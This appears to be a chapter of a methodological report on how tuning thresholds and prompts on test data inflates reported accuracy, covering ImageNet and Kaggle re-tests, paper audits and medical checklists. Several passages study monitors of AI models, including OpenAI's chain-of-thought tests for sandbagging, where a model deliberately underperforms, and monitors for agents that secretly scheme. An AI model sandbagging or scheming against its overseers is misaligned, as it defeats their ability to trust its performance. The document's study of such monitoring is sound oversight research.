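Nghiem and colleagues call a snapshot dangerous if another model judges more than 6% of its answers misaligned, and their monitor raises an alarm if it predicts more than 6%. They chose 6% with the help of cross-validation on four calibration datasets, then tested the monitor on three others. Of the 468 test snapshots, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and raised false alarms on five of the rest (2.0%).

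If the definition of danger stays at 6% and only the alarm level changes, choosing that level after seeing the results could correct at most nine mistakes. That would raise accuracy from 98.1% to at most 100%, so using the preset level lowers accuracy by less than two points.

Moving both thresholds together would be riskier, because it changes which snapshots should trigger an alarm as well as which ones do. A team could look for a cut-off with few snapshots close to it, which would make almost any monitor look accurate. Fixing the cut-off on calibration data prevents this.

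Other features of the test matter more than the threshold. The 468 snapshots come from only 36 training runs, 13 from each, so they provide much less independent evidence than snapshots from 468 separate runs would. Twelve of the runs used a dataset that turned out not to make these models misaligned, and they supply 156 of the 251 safe snapshots, many of which were probably easy to recognise. The monitor raised the alarm in time in 20 of the 24 dangerous runs. Nghiem and colleagues also compared three prediction methods and apparently looked at the test results when they picked one for further analysis. They warn that the monitor may need recalibrating for other kinds of training, and a preset threshold does not protect against that shift.

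### OpenAI's change of filter

The rule for which items count can matter as much as a threshold. OpenAI tests whether a monitor can tell what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In some of these tests, researchers change a prompt to try to cause a certain behaviour, such as *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly). They sample the model 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and estimate the effect as the difference between the two rates of the behaviour. If the change has no effect on a problem, it has caused nothing for the monitor to detect, so the problem should be left out.

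In the original paper, OpenAI's researchers kept every problem whose estimated effect was above zero. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this misled them because, when the true effect is zero, about half of the estimates land above zero by chance. The score then includes many problems with no real effect to detect.

A stricter cut-off removes most of these problems but makes the remaining ones look more convincing than they are. Guan and colleagues considered keeping a problem only if its estimated effect exceeded 1.96 standard errors. This rule again produces the winner's curse, because it uses the same samples to select problems and to estimate their effects. The new filter therefore splits the samples at random, using 60% of them (18 with the change and 18 without) for the 1.96 test and the other 40% to calculate the monitor's score.

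The table shows what each filter would do with 1,000 problems on which the change has no effect and the behaviour occurs half the time. These figures are calculated from the sample sizes and are not OpenAI's results.

| Filter | Problems kept | Average apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate above zero | about 450 | 11 points |
| Estimate above 1.96 standard errors, same samples | about 26 | 30 points |
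| Split samples | about 14 | 19 points |

The split leaves far fewer empty problems in the score, but the remaining 14 still appear to have an effect. This is because Guan and colleagues also require the estimate from the second part of the samples to be above zero, since their metric makes no sense otherwise, and this again selects problems whose estimates are high by chance. Without that requirement, about 33 empty problems would remain, and their average apparent effect would be zero.

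The new filter changed the conclusion of the sandbagging test. The original paper had shown the monitor's score falling late in a training run, which could have meant that the model was learning to hide its sandbagging. With the new filter, fewer than 10% of the problems qualify from about step 600 onwards, and 10% is OpenAI's minimum for reporting a score. Guan and colleagues conclude that the fall was an artefact. They also read samples from before and after the fall, and found that many late wrong answers were on problems with little effect and often differed from the wrong answer hinted at in the prompt.

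The old filter had made oversight look worse than it was, though choosing items by their results usually makes it look better. The filter inflated the apparent effects, but it also meant the monitor had to find sandbagging in answers that were simply wrong. Choosing items this way can therefore lower a reported score as well as raise it, depending on how those items affect the measure.

OpenAI developed the new filter after publishing the old results, and its main real example is the run where the old filter had failed. The argument about independent samples and a simulation in which the right answer was known support the new filter more strongly than that run does. OpenAI has also applied it to the published results for several earlier models, so there is less reason to suspect that it chose the filter to make one of them look better. However, the filter often removes weaker effects. If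 a change raises the rate of a behaviour from 40% to 60%, only about one problem in four would pass the 1.96 test with 18 samples on each side.

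## Re-tests of tuned systems on fresh data

Fixing a threshold in advance stops a team from picking the one that happens to score best on the evaluation set, but the team may still have tuned everything else to that set. A re-test checks all the settings at once. Researchers take systems tuned against an existing test, collect new labelled examples in the same way as the old ones, and score the unchanged systems on them. They then measure how far each system's score falls and check whether the best systems are still the best.

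Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the loss into three parts. In terms of accuracy,

old score − new score = (old score − true accuracy on the old kind of data) + (true accuracy on the old kind − true accuracy on the new kind) + (true accuracy on the new kind − new score).

The difference between a tuned system's original score and its score on fresh data has three parts. The first is the amount by which tuning inflated the original score. The second is distribution shift, because new examples are never exactly like the old ones. The third is sampling noise, which averages zero because nobody tuned on the new examples. Researchers who re-test only one system can't separate these parts, so a large drop doesn't prove that tuning was responsible.

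### New images for two old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had competed for almost ten years on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, and they commonly tuned their models on the test images. Recht and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the originals came from, and two members of the team did the labelling job that students had done before. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images from the photo site Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right object.

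| Benchmark and model | Old test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, a standard deep network | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling noise in the new ImageNet score is at most about one point either way, so it can't explain the drop. But the models' ranking hardly changed.

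Recht and colleagues argue that tuning was not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Each point that a model had gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If tuning had been the main cause, later models should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, because they had more chances to fit the old test.

This argument is weaker than it looks near the top of the scale, because a harder test costs a model at 98% fewer points than a model at 86%. Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model of difficulty, which allows a fairer comparison. Each classifier has a skill *s*, and it gets an image right with probability Φ(*s* − difficulty), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. If the difficulties have a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then

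Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (*s* − *μ*)/√(*σ*² + 1).

A harder test with the same spread lowers this quantity equally for every classifier. If the later models were more overfitted, it would fall further for them.

The published CIFAR-10 accuracies fit the pattern closely. The quantity falls by 0.45 for both the strongest and the weakest of the seven models in the paper's main table, and by 0.42 to 0.47 for the other five. If half a point of the best model's 98.4% had been luck, the pattern would predict about 94.4% on the new images. Its actual score was 95.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 94.5% to 96.4%. On ImageNet, the fall grows from 0.32 for the two weakest of the eight models listed to 0.36 for the strongest, which costs the strongest about 1.5 points. Overfitting could cause that, but so could a new test whose images vary more in difficulty. (These calculations do not appear in the paper.)

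Recht and colleagues acknowledge that neither comparison would detect tuning that inflated every model's score equally, but they have direct evidence that shift can be large. They measured how often workers picked each image as an example of its class, then built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, all containing only correctly labelled images.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who picked each image | Average change in accuracy |
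|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often picked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images alone therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points.

A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching had been biased. This can happen when only about ten workers judge each image. Suppose three quarters of the candidate images would each be picked by 50% of workers in general, and the other quarter by 80%. The images that exactly seven of ten workers pick would then have an average rate of only 61% among workers in general, because many of the 50% images reached seven by chance. A test set chosen to match at 70% would therefore contain harder images than intended. After measuring again and correcting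 for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop. Those 3.6 points could include optimism shared by all the ImageNet models and any remaining shift.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, routinely runs a cleaner version of this experiment. It splits each test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Contestants submit answers for the whole test set without knowing which examples are in which part. They see their public score after every submission, but the private score stays hidden until the end and decides the winner. When the split is random, both parts contain the same kind of data, so a gap between the scores estimates how much tuning to the public score inflated it, without the added effect of a change in the data.

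Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 29 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was no more than about two points, and gaps in either direction were about equally common. Averaging all submissions could hide overfitting by the leaders, so the researchers also looked at the top tenth in each competition. In two of the four largest competitions, the top tenth's public scores were off by about one point: too high in a contest to predict insurance purchases and too low in one on speech recognition.

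Roelofs and colleagues found traces of real overfitting. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Suspiciously large gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, as expected if contestants gradually fitted the public examples. But the insurance contest had almost 200,000 test examples, enough to make even a tiny gap statistically significant. They conclude that overfitting typically reduced accuracy by less than one point.

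The other five accuracy competitions had larger gaps. One didn't split its data randomly. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. A third had only 90 public examples, and the last two had only 209 and 100 private ones. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers, partly because the gap shrank among the best submissions, where overfitting should have been worst. They suggest using at least 10,000 or so test examples.

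That is a reasonable way to study large competitions, but a team with 100 expert labels is much like the outliers. The Kaggle results are therefore good evidence that reusing a large random test set does little harm, but only weak evidence that the same is true of the small test sets common in oversight.

### Why years of reuse did so little harm

The size of the tests explains much of it. The ImageNet test that most researchers reused has 50,000 images, so the standard error at 80% accuracy is 0.18 percentage points. By the bound *σ*√(2 ln *K*), picking the best of a million models would inflate the score by at most 0.9 points on average.

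The bound assumes that the list of models is fixed before anyone sees a score. In practice, researchers design new models after seeing how the old ones did, which can lead to overfitting the test faster. Recht and colleagues offer two reasons why this didn't happen much.

One explanation comes from the Ladder, an algorithm that Blum and Hardt proposed for running competitions. It releases a new score only if that score clearly beats the best so far, so contestants can't build on small differences that are mostly noise. Blum and Hardt suggest that the research community unintentionally does something similar, perhaps because people mostly build on models that clearly beat the record.

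The other reason is that the models resemble each other. Researchers train most of them with similar methods on the same images, and on CIFAR-10 the models shared many errors. Choosing the best of several similar models inflates its score less, as is also true of reworded prompts. Recht and colleagues say that their results offer little evidence for preferring either explanation.

A team tuning a verifier has less protection against overfitting. Its test set is usually far smaller than ImageNet's, and someone who reads the verifier's mistakes and rewrites the prompt to fix them learns much more from the test set than the Ladder would release.

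### Weng's objection to reporting the best network

Weng (2021), in *Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them*, argues that it is invalid to train many networks with different random starting weights and settings, such as the learning rate, and then report only the one with the lowest error. This practice is found throughout deep learning. Trying three values for each of ten settings gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and training each from 20 random starts produces more than a million networks. Weng calls the winner "the luckiest network" and considers its score misleading even if the team chose it on a validation set. He wants papers to report the average and spread of scores across all the networks.

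He is right about any score that a team also used to choose the winner, but he goes too far in concluding that every such selection is flawed. Scoring the winner once on fresh data of the same kind gives an unbiased result.

The re-tests address part of the objection. The rankings held on new images, so most of the differences between published models were real. However, each published model may be the best of many random starts, which would inflate all the scores by similar amounts and leave the ranking unchanged. This inflation would be small on ImageNet, where the best of 20 equally good networks with independent errors would score about 0.3 points too high on 50,000 images. Kaggle contestants can also pick the best of many random starts, and their scores were usually off by less than a point.

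The objection is stronger when the test is small. If 20 verifiers each have a true detection rate of 80% and make independent errors, the highest scorer on a test with 100 bad outputs would appear to catch about 87% or 88% of them.

Re-tests can't resolve Weng's complaint about disclosure. A team that trains a million networks has an advantage over a team that trains ten, and readers can't allow for that advantage unless the paper reports how many networks were trained. Somebody who plans to train one network by the same method also needs the average result, not the best one. Weng presents his own Developmental Networks as the solution because he says they give nearly the same result from any random start, a claim that needs its own evidence.

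### Thresholds for threats that nobody anticipated

Reusing a test did little harm in these studies, but changing the kind of data can do a lot. Dang and colleagues measured the effect of such changes on monitors that reject an image classifier's mistakes. They combined three image datasets, two networks and four scoring methods into 24 monitors, and tested each against nine threats, including unfamiliar objects, blurred or brightened images, and images altered to fool the classifier.

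For each of the 216 pairs of monitor and threat, the researchers scored the monitor on half of the ordinary images and half of the threat's images. They chose the threshold on the other half of the ordinary images, either alone or together with other data. The data used to choose the thresholds never overlapped with the data used for scoring, so tuning on the test data did not inflate the results. Any difference between the thresholds' results therefore comes from the kind of data used to choose them.

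The table shows one case, in which the threat was images altered to fool the classifier. The bad outputs are the classifier's wrong predictions, and each threshold maximizes the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of good outputs passed.

| Data used to choose the threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Geometric mean on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 90.9% | 31.9% | 0.787 |
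| Ordinary images and the same threat | 87.9% | 28.7% | 0.791 |
| Ordinary images and the eight other threats | 61.3% | 15.7% | 0.719 |

Choosing the threshold with eight unrelated threats added made the monitor miss more than a quarter of the errors it would otherwise have caught, although its AUROC stayed at 0.848. Dang and colleagues picked this example for its unusually large differences, but across all 216 pairs, thresholds chosen with the same threat did best. When they chose thresholds by the geometric mean, using ordinary images alone also worked better than adding the other threats.

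Several earlier studies of such monitors split one evaluation set into a part for tuning the settings and a part for testing. Dang and colleagues point out that this approach assumes knowledge of the threat. Splitting the data removes the overstatement of performance, but the result still applies only to threats the team already has examples of.

### Monitors tuned on synthetic transcripts

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to AI agents in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. They studied monitors for *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to cooperate. Each monitor is a language model with a prompt. It reads a record of an agent's actions, without the agent's private reasoning, and rates how suspicious those actions are from 1 to 10.

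Real examples of scheming are rare, so Storf and colleagues had language models write 2,000 transcripts for tuning, half of them with scheming. One generator, STRIDE, writes a whole transcript and revises it until another model judges it realistic. The other, Gloom, has one model act as the agent while another simulates the computer it works on. The test used 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments. In half of them, the agent had secretly completed a harmful task, as confirmed by an automatic check. The researchers dropped about 49% of the runs with a harmful task because the agent didn't complete it, so the test doesn't measure how well monitors detect failed attempts.

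They scored monitors by the area under the ROC curve for false alarm rates up to 20%, scaled so that a perfect monitor gets 1 and one that scores at random gets 0.1. In the lightest form of tuning, they tried 15 prompts with each of three language models and kept the combination that did best on the synthetic transcripts. The combination chosen on Gloom scored 0.853 on the test, and the one chosen on STRIDE scored 0.866.

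Heavier tuning mostly added nothing and sometimes made the monitor worse on the test. Storf and colleagues studied the monitor's mistakes, wrote five revised prompts, kept the best, and repeated this up to three times. They also used two programs that improve prompts automatically. Only the human revisions on STRIDE gave a significant gain over the best of the 15 original prompts. They compare the revision process to whack-a-mole, because fixing one kind of mistake tends to create others. For example, an instruction to be more suspicious when an agent deletes files changes how the monitor rates every transcript.

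Human revision did improve test performance when it began from a one-sentence prompt rather than the best of the 15. One prompt made this way on Gloom reached 0.895, the highest test score in the study, compared with 0.863 for the prompt picked from the 15 on the same data. But the researchers singled it out by its test score, so 0.895 is optimistic, though probably only slightly with 7,500 transcripts.

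A smaller experiment with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, had similar results. Choosing among the 15 prompts raised the test score by 0.19 over an untuned prompt. Human revision, automatic revision and fine-tuning (further training of the model itself) added no significant gain. At the highest fine-tuning speeds, the model's fit to its training transcripts kept improving, while its score on other synthetic transcripts peaked within about 20 training steps and then fell sharply. At the fastest setting, it eventually gave about 87% of those other transcripts a 1 or a 10, the only two answers in its training data, which removed most of the ranking among them.

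Storf and colleagues call the effect of heavy tuning overfitting, which can mean two different problems. A prompt may fit accidents of the particular 1,000 transcripts used for tuning, a problem called optimism that new transcripts from the same generator would expose. A prompt may also fit patterns in the generator's transcripts that don't occur in those of real agents, and it would still look good on new transcripts from that generator because they would contain the same patterns. The researchers' inspection suggests that heavy tuning exploited both noise and such patterns. The decline during fine-tuning can be explained without a distribution shift, because the transcripts that revealed it came from the same generators as the training data.

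The light search probably overstated performance only modestly. Before fixing the size of the tuning sets, Storf and colleagues checked that 1,000 transcripts were enough to rank the prompts stably. They also tried to rule out differences between the tuning and test data as the reason no method scored much higher. They tuned a monitor on 1,000 transcripts that came from the test environments but were not used in the test, and it scored only 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.83). This is weak evidence because closely matched data should have done at least as well as synthetic data, so the lower score suggests that this search was less effective. It also covered only some of the environments.

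The scoring method also avoids the part of the problem that Dang and colleagues studied, because an area under the curve needs no threshold. If a laboratory chose a threshold using synthetic transcripts, the monitor might raise many more or many fewer false alarms on real agents than expected, even if it ranked their transcripts as well as it ranked the synthetic ones.

### How many examples make shift the larger problem

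More labelled examples reduce optimism, but they don't reduce shift if they come from the same source. The bound on optimism therefore gives a rough crossover point. Suppose the true detection rate is *p*, the test has *m* bad outputs, the team tries *K* settings, and shift lowers the detection rate by *d*. The largest possible average optimism equals the loss from shift when

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) ln *K* / *m*) = *d*, or *m* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) ln *K* / *d*².

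For a detection rate of 80%, 20 prompts and a five-point loss from shift, the crossover *m* is about 380 bad outputs. With more than that, the loss from shift is larger than even the worst-case optimism, but with fewer, either could be larger. Trying 4,480 settings instead of 20 raises the crossover only to about 1,080 bad outputs, while halving the loss from shift raises it fourfold.

The next table applies the same bound to tests of different sizes, assuming a true rate of 80% in each. The number of ImageNet models is illustrative, and the small Kaggle contest is the one with 90 public examples.

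| Test | Examples that determine the rate | Settings tried | Largest average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 images | 1,000,000 | 0.9 points |
| Kaggle speech recognition | 3,171 public examples | 24,263 | 3.2 points |
| Small Kaggle contest | 90 public examples | 1,000 | 15.7 points |
| Verifier with many bad outputs | 1,000 bad outputs | 20 | 3.1 points |
| Verifier with few bad outputs | 100 bad outputs | 20 | 9.8 points |

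The Kaggle researchers' minimum of 10,000 examples applies to accuracy, which uses every example. A verifier's detection rate uses only the bad outputs, so if a test has 10,000 outputs but only 100 bad ones, the last row applies to that rate. The actual optimism is usually well below these limits. But the limits don't hold for a team that keeps writing new prompts in response to the test, because it can fit particular examples after only a few attempts.

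A ranking is more likely to survive a re-test when the gaps between scores are large relative to their standard errors. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% on the old test, with a standard error of about 0.2 points each, so luck could reorder only models with close scores. Two prompts only two points apart, like the pair in the earlier example, are much harder to separate. If their true detection rates are 80% and 78% and their errors are independent, the weaker prompt will look better on about 36% of tests with 100 bad outputs.

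## Audits of how often published work tunes on its test data

Researchers audit samples of published papers to estimate how many tune on their test data. They write a checklist of faults, have reviewers check every paper in the sample against it, and count the papers with each fault. Re-tests can't provide this estimate because they only measure how much tuning inflated the scores of particular systems.

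An audit can show how common a practice is without showing how much it changed the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the papers in a field choose thresholds on their test data, and that doing so raises a paper's reported detection rate by an average of 5 points. The field's average reported detection rate is then 1.5 points too high. An audit can estimate the 30%, but the 5 points must come from other work, such as the resampling studies of depression questionnaires.

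### Thirty papers on computer security

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) audited 30 papers from the previous ten years of four leading security conferences. Many of these papers describe systems that work much like verifiers, in that they score programs, network traffic or code and flag items that look malicious or unsafe.

One of the ten faults on the checklist is *biased parameter selection*, in which a method's final settings "indirectly depend on the test set". Arp and colleagues give two examples, tuning a learning algorithm's settings on the test data and calibrating a threshold on it. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), a shorter republication of the study, keeps only the threshold example. It describes a network intrusion detector whose threshold is chosen from the ROC curve on the test set. Real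 traffic is so varied that an operator may struggle to find a threshold that gives the two error rates measured on the test set.

| Reviewers' verdict on biased parameter selection | Papers |
|---|---|
| Present | 3 |
| Partly present, or acknowledged in the paper | 2 |
| Not present | 9 |
| Unclear from the text | 16 |

Arp and colleagues summarise this as "10% present", which counts only the first row. Reviewers could judge only 14 papers, and five of those (36%) had the fault at least in part. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for that share is 13% to 65%. The share in the whole sample could be from 17%, if none of the unclear papers tuned on their test data, to 70%, if all of them did.

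The 16 unclear verdicts matter more than the three clear ones. Reviewers marked a paper unclear when it didn't describe its settings or how the researchers had tuned them. For more than half of these papers, readers therefore couldn't tell whether the reported performance was overstated.

The checklist also counts post-hoc tuning under two faults. Arp and colleagues treat biased parameter selection as a special case of *data snooping*, which means using information that would not be available in practice. Their appendix says data snooping includes using the test set to choose features, and tuning settings by cross-validation on the final test set and then reporting those same results. It also includes using unavailable information to filter the data, such as dropping apps that too few virus scanners had flagged. The reviewers found data snooping at least partly present in 73% of the papers,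 but that figure also covers faults unrelated to tuning, such as training a malware detector on samples from a later period than those it must detect. The published counts don't separate tuning from these other faults, so the true rate of post-hoc tuning could be well above 10%.

Even a clear definition leaves borderline cases. In one of their own experiments, Arp and colleagues compare a published detector of software vulnerabilities with a much simpler model. They report detection rates of 81.8% and 96.3%, respectively, on unseen data, both at a false alarm rate of 2.9%. They presumably picked each threshold on the test data to get exactly that rate. That is a reasonable way to compare two detectors, but a strict reviewer could count it as calibrating a threshold on test data.

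### How far to trust the count

Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disputes. If they still disagreed about how serious a fault was, they chose the milder verdict. The two reviewers' agreement before they settled disputes was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers revised the criteria twice and re-evaluated the finished reviews each time.

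The choice of papers is a bigger weakness. Arp and colleagues skimmed papers from the four conferences and picked 30 that used machine learning prominently and covered a range of topics. They say this selection is not entirely free from bias. Three of the auditors co-wrote one of the 30, a study of malware classifiers called TESSERACT. The percentages describe influential security papers of the 2010s and may not hold for other fields.

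The auditors also sent a survey to 135 authors of the audited papers. The 49 who replied had written 13 of the 30 papers. All agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the ten faults, and they named 2.8 on average. On parameter selection, 62% said researchers can easily avoid the fault in most cases, which tied for the highest figure for any fault. The 62% may refer to 8 of 13 papers rather than about 30 authors, because most of the percentages Arp and colleagues give for individual faults match whole numbers out of 13. Respondents most often named other faults as frequent in security papers, above all testing only in the laboratory.

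Arp and colleagues agree that the remedy is easy, since a separate validation set is enough, though setting one aside is harder for a team with few expert labels.

The audit did not estimate how much biased parameter selection changes results. Its experiments, in four areas of security, measured the effects of other faults. In one, removing unused code from the test files of two systems that identify a program's author reduced accuracy by 48%. The audit included no similar experiment on tuned thresholds, so the results of the five affected papers could have been off by half a point or by ten.

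### The later audit of language-model papers

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a newer audit of security papers that use or test large language models. Three of the earlier auditors took part. The team included all 72 papers that met its criteria from eight security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, rather than hand-picking papers as in the first audit.

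The new checklist of nine faults doesn't include tuning on test data, so the two audits can't show whether the practice has become more or less common. The omission doesn't mean that the practice has died out, because Evertz and colleagues wanted to complement the earlier work with faults that are new or worse in language models.

| | Arp and colleagues | Evertz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 30 | 72 |
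| Tuning on test data, at least partly present | 5 (17%), with 16 unclear | not on the checklist |
| Data snooping or leakage, at least partly present | 22 (73%) | 20 (28%), with another 27 (38%) likely |
| Fewest faults in any paper | 3 | 1 |
| Share of faults that the papers discuss | 22% | 16% |

The row on snooping and leakage compares different things. Evertz and colleagues count leakage only if it affects the model directly, usually because test items may have been in its training data. Their audit has no category for a team that tries 20 prompts on its test set and keeps the best, because doing so doesn't change the model itself.

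The fault on the checklist closest to post-hoc tuning is *prompt sensitivity*, which the reviewers found present, partly present or likely in 23 papers (32%). It is almost the opposite problem. A paper has this fault if it uses one fixed prompt for every model, or a prompt too vague for the task, so that its results may depend on an arbitrary choice of words. Evertz and colleagues call the prompt a tunable setting and recommend optimising it for each combination of task and model, but in their advice on prompts they don't specify which data to use. A team that optimised its prompts on the evaluation set would avoid this fault but report performance that is too high.

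Their work on leakage also shows that a count can overstate a problem. Reviewers marked leakage as "likely" if, for example, a test set had been public before the model's training data ended. Evertz and colleagues checked one such set, PrimeVul, which contains vulnerable code from well-known open-source projects. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) and 100 functions. None of the models could complete any of them, even approximately. A model can learn from an item without being able to recite it, but the researchers consider leakage unlikely in this case.

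Reviewers also found leakage hard to judge. Their agreement on it was only 0.28 on Fleiss' kappa, another scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.77 for prompt sensitivity.

Leakage can have a large effect when it occurs. Evertz and colleagues trained small models to find vulnerabilities in three datasets and deliberately added part of the test set to the training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, by 0.08 to 0.11. The count of papers did not measure this effect, and neither team ran a similar experiment for tuning.

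The most common fault in the newer audit was failing to identify the model precisely enough for others to use the same one, which affects tuned settings indirectly. Of the 72 papers, 53 (74%) had this fault and another nine had it in part. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published detector of hateful tweets whose authors had named the model only as GPT-4. They calibrated the detector on earlier tweets and tested it on a separate set of later ones.

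| Model version | Detection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 82% | 89% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 41% | 77% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 62% | 82% |

The later versions apparently set a higher bar for calling a tweet hateful. Evertz and colleagues think a better-tailored prompt could probably correct this. But a prompt or threshold is specific to the exact model it was tuned on, and readers can't identify that model from most of the audited papers.

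### Screening studies that recommend their own threshold

Depression-screening studies are easier to audit, because they usually report the threshold that did best on their own data. In the review of 172 such studies that Levis and colleagues cite, the median sample was 194 people, and the median number with depression was about 20. The best threshold differed from the standard one in 76% of the studies. In 40% of those studies, the researchers recommended using their own threshold for people like their participants. That is about 52 studies, or three in ten of all those reviewed.

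It is a mistake to recommend a threshold based on about 20 cases and to report its accuracy on those same cases. Finding an unusual threshold is not a fault in itself, since 67% to 83% of the PHQ-9 samples, depending on their size, produced a threshold other than the best one by chance.

The review *Depression Screening and Patient Outcomes in Cancer* found the same practice on a smaller scale. Nine studies of the depression part of the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, a short questionnaire, chose the best threshold using their own data. Each study had between 14 and 40 cases, and the chosen thresholds ranged from 5 to 11. Only three studies used a threshold fixed in advance (8 or 11), and these reported detection rates of 7% to 50%.

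Those low figures don't show how much the other nine studies overstated their results. The standard thresholds may be too high for cancer patients, and with so few cases the rates are very noisy.

### How medicine turned the problem into a checklist question

Many people who write systematic reviews of medical tests use QUADAS-2, a checklist published in 2011, to judge how far to trust each study. It covers the choice of patients, the test under study, the method that supplies the correct answers, and the flow of patients through the study. In the part on the test, reviewers must answer yes, no or unclear to the question "If a threshold was used, was it pre-specified?" If the answer is no, the reported accuracy may be biased, and reviewers can rate the study as being at high risk of bias. The original QUADAS checklist of 2003 had 14 questions, none of them about whether thresholds were pre-specified.

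QUADAS-C, released in 2021, extends the QUADAS-2 questions to studies that compare several tests. Under STARD 2015, a separate guideline for authors, they should state their thresholds and say which were set in advance and which were found by exploring the data. If authors follow it, reviewers have less need to answer "unclear", which was by far the most common verdict on tuning in the first security audit.

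The question is easy to ask and doesn't require anyone to estimate the size of the bias. In AI oversight, the answer would be "no" for the fact-checking team's first-round result and for the main comparison of proof checkers, but "yes" for the thresholds in the proof-checking appendix. The question covers only thresholds, not prompts or other settings. The checklist also hasn't ended the practice in medicine, since Levis and colleagues describe the review of 172 studies as recent.

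### Official guidance and audits of AI oversight

There is no known equivalent of the QUADAS-2 question in the 2025 and 2026 guidance on AI evaluation from NIST or the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. This isn't based on a systematic search, so one may exist. NIST does publish thresholds in advance for its speaker recognition evaluations, but that rule applies to one series of competitions.

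There is also no known audit limited to papers on AI oversight. The fact-checking and proof-checking studies show that tuning on test data occurs in this field, but not how often, because both teams reported how they chose their thresholds and a team that didn't report this would go unnoticed.

The security audit gives a rough idea of how many papers an audit of AI oversight research would need. Reviewers would need clear verdicts on about 100 papers to estimate, within ten percentage points, the share that tune on their test data. If half the papers left out how the researchers chose their settings, as in the security audit, reviewers would have to read about 200, and the estimate would still describe only the papers that disclose enough to judge.

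## Ways to choose parameters without spoiling the test

A team can prevent tuning from inflating its results in several ways. These differ in how many labels they need and how strong a guarantee they give. The least demanding needs no extra labels.

### Fixing the settings in advance

The team chooses every setting before anyone sees a result on the evaluation set, and records the choices with the date. The record should cover the threshold, the prompt, the exact model version, the number of votes, and the rules for handling ties and dropping items. The measured rates are then unbiased estimates of the rates on new outputs of the same kind, however small the evaluation set is.

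The settings have to come from somewhere other than the test results, such as a cost calculation, an earlier study or a software default. If they don't suit the verifier, it will perform badly, but the test will still measure that performance accurately.

Scientists call such a public record *preregistration*. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) accept that it is safe but say it is burdensome and can limit which analyses a researcher carries out. For example, a team that discovers an unexpected kind of error halfway through a study can't adapt its prompt to catch it. The team can still try a new prompt afterwards, as long as it reports the recorded version as the main result and labels the other as exploratory. Preregistration is also weaker on a public benchmark, because the team may have chosen its settings after reading how similar verifiers did on the same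 items.

### A separate calibration set

A team that doesn't already have good settings can choose them using a calibration set, then measure performance on a separate evaluation set. This performance estimate is unbiased no matter how many settings the team tried, because the team didn't use the evaluation outputs to choose among them.

Splitting the data makes the measured detection rate noisier. Suppose a team has 200 labelled outputs, 40 of them bad, and divides each kind evenly between a tuning set and an evaluation set. If the true detection rate is 80%, the estimate from the 20 bad outputs in the evaluation set has a standard error of 8.9 percentage points, compared with 6.3 points using all 40. Judging by the PHQ-9 samples, tuning and scoring on all 200 outputs would overstate the detection rate by about 3 points. Combined with the 6.3-point standard error, that bias gives a typical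 error of about 7 points, which is still smaller than 8.9. In a single small study, the unbiased estimate can therefore be further from the truth than the biased one.

Splitting the data is still usually better than tuning and testing on the same data. Testing on only part of the data makes the estimate noisier, but a confidence interval reflects that noise, and it averages out over many studies. Tuning on the test data nearly always overstates performance, so the error doesn't average out, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for it.

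A team that only wants to meet a false alarm limit can set the threshold from good outputs alone. It can then use 100 of the good outputs for calibration and keep the other 60, along with all 40 bad ones, for evaluation. This doesn't work if the team also compares prompts by their detection rates, because that comparison requires bad outputs.

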